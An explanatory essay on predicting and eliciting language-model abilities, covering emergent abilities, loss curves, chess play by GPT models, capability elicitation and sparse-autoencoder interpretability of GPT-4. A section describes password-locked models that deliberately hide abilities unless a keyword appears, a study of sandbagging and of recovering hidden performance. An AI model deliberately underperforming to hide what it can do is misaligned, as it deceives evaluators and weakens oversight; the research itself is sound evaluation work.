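Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing £50 and a 10% chance of winning £20, and wins. The bet loses £43 on average, so the right answer to whether taking it was a good decision is still "no".

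The solved examples at the start of the prompt make the task difficult. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that every good bet in these examples wins and every bad one loses. The answers given are correct, but a model could get them all right just by checking whether the bet won. In the final question, the outcome no longer matches the odds, so a model that checks the outcome will give a different answer from one that judges the odds.

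Among OpenAI's earlier models, from ada to GPT-3.5, accuracy fell as the models got bigger. GPT-4 did far better than any of them, although the trend suggested it would do worst. Perhaps the intermediate models had become good at spotting the pattern in the examples before they were good at working out the odds. OpenAI offered the case only as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict, and noted that other researchers had recently seen similar reversals.

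### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Hindsight Neglect is unusual because the trend changed direction. A more common worry is that there may be no trend to extend until the ability has already appeared. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply.

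Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump may come from the scoring. If an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model has to get all ten tokens right. If errors are independent, the chance of that is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right |
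|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test has 100 questions with ten-token answers, and every token must be right, a model that gets half its tokens right would probably score zero and appear to have no ability. As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 99%, the expected score rises from 11% to 90%, so the score can rise sharply even if the model improves gradually.

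Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, so that an answer lost points for each token that needed correcting. The jumps turned into fairly smooth slopes. They also looked at BIG-bench, a collection of tasks that accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. Over 92% of the abilities reported as emergent on it came from two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option highest. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that scoring produced the jumps, though they did not think it explained everything.

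But people often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number correct goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Jason Wei made a similar point in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer such as 37 is no use to them.

The jump is therefore real for users, but the smoother measure helps forecasters because it shows progress from 50% to 80% per token long before the test score changes. It helps only if someone has already thought of the task, knows roughly how long the answers are and has a sensible way to give partial credit. Arithmetic meets those conditions, but partial credit is harder to define for a legal argument.

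### How often task scores follow a curve

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the likeliest wrong one 0.08, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25, so it answers incorrectly even though the right option's probability has doubled. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict the probability of every wrong option, which can't be determined from the loss on ordinary text.

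*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results and found that scores closely followed a simple, predictable curve on only 39% of the tasks. On other tasks, scores jumped, got worse with scale or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also change the pattern completely. The test was fairly strict, since a task that doesn't fit one simple type of curve might fit another, but a forecaster would have to choose the right type before seeing the results.

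Snell, Wallace and colleagues had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They trained small models further on a task the models could not yet do, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. From the pattern, they could sometimes predict whether a model with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without the extra training. That range is much shorter than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, but the method works on tasks that the small models initially cannot do.

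Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's loss is a better guide to its abilities than its parameter count. They trained models of several sizes and found that scores on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for each size. This was true even with smoother scoring. If they are right, the loss can indicate when an ability will appear, but only if the threshold for that ability is already known.

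### OpenAI's record of its own losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should use this measure to compare their progress.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

OpenAI again used its own code as the test text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the post, gives the losses in this table and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The other columns follow from the losses.

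| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematics problems |

The typical probability of the right token rose from 40% with GPT-4 to 47% with the newer model. That increase looks small, but Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to the newer model, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's chat system.

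Pachocki expects more field-changing abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today. OpenAI may be able to say roughly when its loss will reach 0.70, but the right-hand column of the table was compiled in hindsight. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

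As KIberblick notes, nobody knows where the floor is either (the c in OpenAI's formula), so the drop of 0.15 could be a huge step or a moderate one. If the floor for this code is 0.6, the newer model has removed almost half of the loss that GPT-4 still had above it, but if the floor is 0.3, it has removed only a quarter.

### Creating an ability and bringing it out

Pachocki also argues in the post that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that pretraining has already created, though from a distance each may seem designed for a particular ability. Pachocki describes pretraining as much simpler than these techniques and harder to interpret. On this view, pretraining creates abilities that nobody can fully predict, and later methods elicit them.

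GPT-4's base model already benefited somewhat from writing down intermediate steps. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which do this at length before they answer. Those models were much more capable, but the loss barely changed. According to Anthropic figures reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

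Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by letting base models try each problem many times. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved at least as many problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer and found that it could solve some problems that its base model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had.

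Both results can be true, since the two groups used different amounts of training. Together they make it hard to draw a firm line between creating a capability and eliciting one. A few examples in a prompt can hardly teach a model a new branch of mathematics, but months of reinforcement learning might. The distinction works best for models of GPT-4's generation, which had little post-training compared with pretraining.

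### Seven times faster

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's figures two days after they came out. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate.

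A forecaster who extended the line in late 2025 would have been badly wrong. OpenAI's formula relates loss to compute, while this graph relates loss to dates, so the error doesn't show that the formula failed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether OpenAI trained bigger models or found better ways to train them.

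On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also offered a rather mundane explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation. It fits the earlier part of the record, since Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

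That flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a model's penalties on a piece of code add up to 200. The average loss per token is 0.80 if the tokenizer cuts the code into 250 tokens, but 0.91 if a new one cuts it into 220 longer tokens, though the model predicts the code equally well in both cases. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

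If the acceleration is real, one might expect a similar bend in broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no such bend in its own index or in Epoch AI's. It also reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, for instance to reason. Progress of that kind would raise test scores without lowering the loss, and OpenAI's models may have relied on it more at some times than at others. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

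### Anthropic's criticism

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on the loss, and not cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

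The main objection is that the loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 is an even stronger example because this large model had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, as 凤凰网 reports. A limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

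These scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one number. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of tests, mostly its own, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Outsiders therefore can't check the exact figures. The general pattern is hard to doubt, though, because Pachocki also accepts that reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

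Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily get round such a limit by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended aims. These arguments are mainly about regulation, but the first also matters for prediction, because the loss is a poor basis for forecasts if companies have a reason to distort it.

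### Claude Mythos Preview

These forecasting problems also apply to dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. It said the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

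People could have predicted that Anthropic's models would be able to break programs, even though the models were not explicitly trained to do so. Anthropic had put a great deal of effort into making them good at programming, and someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often break it. It was hard to predict when the ability would arrive and how strong it would be.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. A forecaster who extended the existing trend would have expected exploitation skills like these around the end of 2026, but they arrived in the spring.

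Anthropic's own index gives a similar estimate of the model's overall capability. Its trend line, fitted to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only a point above it, within the margin of error. The two estimates use different tests, so the difference between five months and seven may not be meaningful. But they are close enough to fit Anthropic's account that the hacking ability came with a general improvement.

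Seven months is not a large error for a forecast of this kind, although it is a long time for the people who have to repair the software. Epoch AI could measure the error only because researchers had tested models on software flaws for years, which provided a trend to compare Mythos Preview with. Nobody yet has a trend line for the abilities that Pachocki expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

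## Chess and other abilities found after training

OpenAI's forecasts from smaller models covered skills it had thought to test. In September 2023, soon after OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing ordinary text, users found that it could play chess, a skill OpenAI had not advertised. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and casual player, wrote that the model could win their games, while GPT-4 couldn't get through a game without making a few illegal moves.

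Players record chess games in a text format called Portable Game Notation (PGN). A file starts with a header giving the players' names and ratings, followed by numbered moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Users gave the model a header and the moves so far, and the model continued the file with the next move.

Chess ratings use the Elo scale. A player rated R should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

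points per game against an opponent rated Q, where a win is one point and a draw is half. A player who is 400 points ahead should therefore take about 91% of the points.

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) tested the claims on a budget of $100. Four OpenAI models played 878 games, most of them against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. A model lost the game if it made an illegal move.

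| Model | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Elo, all games | Elo, legal games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 439 | 16% | 1,696 | 1,743 |
| gpt-4 (chat) | 94 | 32% | 1,305 | 1,371 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 30 | 93% | too few legal games | too few legal games |
| text-davinci-003 | 52 | 98% | too few legal games | too few legal games |

These figures combine games played at two temperatures. Over all games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reached a rating of 1,742 at a temperature of 0 and 1,519 at 0.8. Acher's final estimate was about 1,750, give or take 50, which is the level of a good club player and far below that of a master.

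The 16% figure overstates how often the model broke the rules. In 53 of those 70 games, its "illegal move" was "1-0" or the start of it, the notation for a win by White. When it wrote this, it was nearly always playing Black in a lost position, so the move could charitably be counted as resigning. Excluding these cases, as well as unfinished pawn promotions and stray comments, 1.4% of the games contained an illegal move. GPT-4's illegal moves, by contrast, were mostly real violations, such as moving a piece to a square it could not reach.

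Acher also had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play 73 games that began with ten random moves, which produce positions that hardly ever occur in real chess. The model still played legally in 71 of the games, so it must have learned something general about how the pieces move rather than simply memorising games.

### Games by players rated 1,800 or higher

Three months later, OpenAI disclosed part of the explanation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, and only games with players rated 1,800 or higher.

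This statement is about GPT-4, whose pretraining data the models in that study shared. A footnote excludes GPT-3.5 from the series, so OpenAI has not confirmed what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on. A similar collection of games is a reasonable guess, but it would not explain why GPT-4, which is known to have trained on these games, played much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in Acher's tests.

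Chess was built into GPT-4 in the sense that OpenAI chose to include chess games in the pretraining data and set a minimum rating for them. OpenAI hasn't said whether it wanted a chess player or just a tidier dataset. GPT-4 learned chess during pretraining, and there is no sign that anyone coded how a knight moves or what checkmate is. Unlike a chess program, it was trained to predict the moves people actually played, including their mistakes.

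The choice of training data can shape an ability in considerable detail. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) compares several language models trained on chess. One of them, by Adam Karvonen, learned from games in which a strong engine always played White. It played at about 2,000 Elo as White and lost every game as Black, although nobody had programmed that weakness. A Llama model in the same comparison reached an estimated 2,630 Elo, which is grandmaster level, so the architecture of language models is not a major obstacle to playing well.

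### A file and a conversation

Acher suspected that training GPT-4 for chat had made it worse at chess. The tests can't quite establish this, because the models differed in more than their post-training and also received the games in different formats. The instruct model received a PGN file, while the chat models received an instruction to play like a grandmaster and then one message per move.

Later experiments suggest that the form of the prompt matters a great deal. Willison (2024) describes work by the blogger Dynomight, who found that every model tested was terrible at chess except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight then looked for a better prompt for GPT-4o, a chat model. The two most helpful changes were giving it three examples of a game with a valid next move and having it repeat the whole game before adding its own move. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

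Three examples are too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must have had most of the ability already, and the usual chat format did not bring it out. Repeating the game probably helps because the model then produces text that looks like the files it was trained on, and the next move is the natural continuation. Small details of the prompt can matter for the same reason. Dynomight found that open-weight models played much worse if the prompt ended with a space. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the beginning of the following token, so a prompt that stops after the space is unusual text.

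Changing the names and ratings in the PGN header, however, made no clear difference in Acher's tests. The original header named Magnus Carlsen, and some people had thought that a famous name made the prompt work.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 newer models in another format. A model could ask for the current board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, but it never saw the earlier moves. Its opponent picked legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, most of which must have run close to the limit of 100 moves. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won every game at its medium setting. At its low setting, it also played against a chess engine and earned a rating of about 758.

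The rating of 758 can't be compared with Acher's 1,750, so it doesn't show that models have got worse at chess since 2023. The weaker models lost 72% of games by breaking the rules of the exercise, for example by failing to choose one of the three permitted actions. The random opponent checkmated them in only 2.8% of games. The models also weren't given the list of earlier moves, so they couldn't continue a PGN file, which is what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was good at.

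*ChessBench* (2026), a July report with the byline "Claude.ai", attributes the poor chess of general models to their failure to keep track of the board. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time on its own and 73% of the time when given a list of legal moves. But a model that only had trouble tracking the board should have picked a legal move from the list nearly every time. GPT-4, a much older model, made legal moves more than 99% of the time in Acher's games against Stockfish, so the 8% probably reflects the set-up as much as the model. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

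### Exam scores before and after post-training

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on exams rather than chess. On the multiple-choice parts, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Because the scores were so close, OpenAI attributed the model's exam ability to pretraining.

That is the simplest explanation, because post-training used far less data and could hardly have taught the model law, biology and art history without changing the average.

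However, the two versions could have about the same average even if each did better on different exams, and none of the exams tested chess. The comparison also left out essays and other free responses, where OpenAI thought a model trained to follow instructions would have an unfair advantage, though essay writing is the ability many users care about. Because both versions had the same pretraining, comparing their scores also can't show whether the base model worked out the answers or had seen similar questions.

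Multiple-choice questions suit a base model well because a page of solved questions followed by an unsolved one is a common kind of document, and the answer is a single letter. In chess, however, the chat format moved the model away from the kind of document it was trained on. Both results are consistent with post-training having changed GPT-4's behaviour more than its capability. The question of which had changed arose again when GPT-4 began answering questions about prime numbers differently.

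### The best result so far

These cases suggest a way to define capability more precisely. It is the best result a model can achieve over all permitted set-ups:

capability = max over s in S of score(s)

Here s is one combination of prompt, tools, extra training and computing budget, and S is the set of combinations that count. A tester can try only some of them, and an untried one may do better, so the best score found is a lower bound.

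The 2023 essay *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that, despite the many funny videos of ChatGPT making absurd moves, the model could play properly with a suitable prompt, at a rating of around 1,000. The essay now opens with a correction saying that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at 1,800 to 2,000, so even an author looking for hidden abilities had underestimated this one. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out new abilities in models long after the models were released.

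When a tester tries many set-ups, some will do well by luck. A model that guesses on a test of 20 true-or-false questions has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right with any one prompt. If the tester tries 100 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt scores 15 or more is 88%. The tester should therefore run the winning prompt again on new questions before reporting its score.

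When every attempt fails, statistics can still limit how often the model succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 attempts:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

At a rate of 1% or more, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

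Even a success rate below 1% can be enough for someone who can recognise a correct answer and try many times. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one correct answer. If the ability is harmful, an attacker may need only one success.

The attempts must also be independent. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so 300 identical prompts amount to little more than one attempt. The result applies only to the set-up tested, because the calculation accounts for chance but not for a poor prompt. Three hundred failures by GPT-4o in an ordinary chat would not have shown anything about how it plays after repeating the game.

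### Models with a hidden ability

Nobody knows how far GPT-4's best result so far is from the best possible one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a keyword and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the keyword showed what the model could do. The researchers then tried to recover that performance by further training, without using the keyword.

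For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When a weaker model wrote the examples, performance stayed below the known maximum no matter how many the researchers used. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that is better than the people or programs available to write examples.

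Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with rewards instead of examples. This worked for programming if the locked model was already right often enough. It did poorly in mathematics because rewards can only strengthen behavior that occurs at least occasionally, and the model almost never produced a correct solution.

A keyword is a simple lock, and the researchers had first trained most of these models to do the task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with models that had learned the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. An ability hidden for some natural reason could be even harder to find.

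Burns and colleagues found related evidence in GPT-4 itself by training its base model on answers, including mistakes, from a model at the level of GPT-2. If the weak teacher gets 60% right, and GPT-4 would get 90% after training on correct answers, a student that gets 75% has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% of it when the training also encouraged confidence in its own answers. The teacher could not have supplied knowledge it lacked, so the improvement must have come from pretraining.

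On chess puzzles, however, some large models that learned from a very weak teacher did worse than the same models with only their pretraining on real games.

### Improving a model with 26 bytes

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7.6 billion parameters. The researchers left all its original weights unchanged and trained 13 new parameters, rewarding the model for correct answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, part of which OpenAI included in GPT-4's training. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%.

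Each new number controls a change to a large grid of weights. In the simplest version,

W′ = W + v × UΣPVᵀ

where W is the original grid and W′ the adjusted one. U, Σ and V come from a standard calculation that finds the strongest directions in W, and P is a small grid of random numbers that never changes. Training sets only v, which decides how much of this ready-made adjustment to add. Several grids share the same v, which is how the total gets down to 13.

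Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as the alphabet typed out once, which is too little to hold a course in school mathematics. Anyone who has the original model and the fixed random grids needs only those 26 bytes to reproduce the improved model.

The 15-point jump probably exaggerates the gain in mathematics. Another comparison in the same work takes the untrained model's score from other researchers' tests, where it was 88.2% on GSM8K rather than 76%. The version with 13 trained parameters scores 91.8% in that comparison. The 12-point difference between two tests of the same model suggests that some of the improvement came from giving answers in the expected form.

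The harder tests are better evidence. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, the results were:

| Parameters trained | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

When the researchers trained the model to imitate written solutions instead of rewarding correct answers, 13 parameters brought it to only 83% on GSM8K. They suggest that imitation uses the parameters' limited capacity to learn the wording of the solutions, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the 26 bytes would partly have brought out what the model had already memorized.

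### Was the ability there before?

A sceptic may object that counting abilities gained through extra training or tools stretches the word "capability" too far, because it would then cover almost anything. With enough training, a network that starts with random weights would learn chess too, and any model that can run Stockfish will beat the world champion.

The objection is fair, and Queen, a chess-playing language model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, is a good example. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen is rated 2,697, but it contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that reads the board. That network alone is rated 2,987. Without it, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen can play chess, but its language model mostly puts the engine's judgement into words.

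Greenblatt and colleagues allow only "reasonable" prompts, meaning those that don't supply the ability themselves. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Their definition leaves out further training, but the same idea can be applied to training by asking how much information it adds. If a small amount of information produces a large ability, most of that ability must have been in the model already.

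A PGN header is a few hundred characters long and contains no advice about chess. The 13 numbers hold 208 bits. Queen, by contrast, includes an engine network already trained to play chess.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. In their setup, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. Each answer takes as many bits as the model's loss on it, calculated with a base-2 logarithm, so an answer the model confidently and correctly predicts takes almost none. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice.

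Some of those bits were unavoidable, because even the trained model doesn't predict perfectly. The excess description length, or EDL, subtracts them:

EDL = (bits sent for n answers) − n × (average bits per new answer after training)

Two hypothetical models show why this is useful. Both start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and after 1,000 examples both have a loss of 0.1 bits. The first reaches that level after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its average excess is 0.45 bits and its EDL is 450 bits. Their test scores match both before and after training, but the second model absorbed 100 times as much information. It seems to have learned something new, while the first seems to have only identified the task.

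Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count*, a study of several model families, found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. Sometimes a single example was enough to elicit the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between an untrained and a fully trained model. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

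*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* comes close to a controlled test. The researchers trained three sizes of the same model on the same 29 worked examples of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version improved substantially, while the 1.5- and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse, so the examples alone can't account for the large model's ability. Morris and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter model with even less, though they used rewards and mathematics problems, so the failure of the 29 examples doesn't show that a model of that size has no reasoning ability to elicit.

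Extra computing can be counted the same way. A model that reasons for longer receives no new information, so whatever it works out counts as its own. But a program that picks the one correct answer out of 1,000 attempts adds about 10 bits. Monkeys typing at random on 27 keys will eventually produce a working program of 100 characters, but picking it out would take about 475 bits, which is enough to specify the whole program.

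There is no sharp boundary between a small amount of information and a large one. Months of reinforcement learning fall somewhere in the middle, so researchers still disagree about whether it creates abilities or brings out existing ones. The difference matters most for dangerous abilities because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, someone with little money or data may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more.

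However, no one can count how many bits a prompt or training method added until someone finds one that works. Until September 2023, hardly anyone outside OpenAI had a reason to prompt gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with a PGN file.

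## Reading GPT-4's internal activity

Prompting can reveal an ability only if someone thinks to test for it. OpenAI has GPT-4's weights, so it can also record every number the model computes while producing an answer. In 2024, its researchers published an attempt to find recognisable concepts in those numbers.

Reading a model's internal activity isn't easy even with the weights. The small network that learned to add had only one task, and the researchers studying it knew what kind of pattern to look for. A language model uses the same neurons for many tasks, and a neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A concept may also appear only as a pattern across many neurons.

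### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a model has only two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, and must represent whether a text is in French, whether it is about food and whether it is about law. It can give each concept its own direction, with the three directions 120° apart.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Food | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

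Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, and a value of −0.5 could mean either food or law. Food and law each need both neurons.

The model computes a score for each concept by multiplying the two neurons' values by that concept's row and adding the results. An English text about food produces (−0.5, 0.87), so the score for food is about 1, and the scores for French and law are both about −0.5. If later layers ignore negative scores, only food is detected, which is correct.

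Concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. A French recipe produces (0.5, 0.87), so French and food each score only 0.5. A French text about food law produces (0, 0), the same as an English text about neither food nor law. The arrangement, which researchers call superposition, therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at once. This is usually the case, because most concepts are absent from most texts. A list of thousands of numbers has room for far more directions than a list of two, with less interference between them.

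### 16 million features

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tried to undo this kind of packing in GPT-4. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features. They trained it in four steps.

1. They ran text through GPT-4 in pieces of 64 tokens and recorded the internal list of numbers for each token, five-sixths of the way through the network. They subtracted the average from each list and scaled it to a standard length. Call the result x.
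2. An encoder gave each of 16 million features a score. It kept the k highest scores and set all the others to zero.
3. A decoder multiplied each surviving score by that feature's direction and added everything up, which gave a reconstruction, x̂.
4. Training adjusted the encoder and decoder to make the squared difference between x and x̂ smaller.

In symbols:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

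loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here W_enc and W_dec are grids of trained weights, b_pre is a trained offset, and z is the list of feature scores, nearly all of which are zero. The autoencoder learns its features during training, without people specifying them in advance.

For example, the two-neuron model might produce the list (0.9, 0.1). Using the three directions from the table and an offset of zero, the encoder computes scores of 0.9 for French, −0.36 for food and −0.54 for law. With k set to 1, it keeps only the French score. The decoder then returns (0.9, 0), and the squared error is 0.01.

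Earlier autoencoders penalized the total of all the scores instead of fixing the number of active features. This kept most features at zero but also shrank the scores that should have been large. Keeping only the k highest scores avoids this. Another problem was that some features stopped activating altogether. Without precautions, up to 90% did, but in the GPT-4 autoencoder only 7% did, which left nearly 15 million in use after training on 40 billion tokens.

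A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible internal state its own feature. It would then reconstruct every state perfectly with k set to 1, but the features wouldn't explain anything.

### What the reconstruction loses

A more telling test is to replace the real activity in GPT-4 with the reconstruction and then run the remaining layers. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that this made GPT-4's predictions worse, raising its loss to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute".

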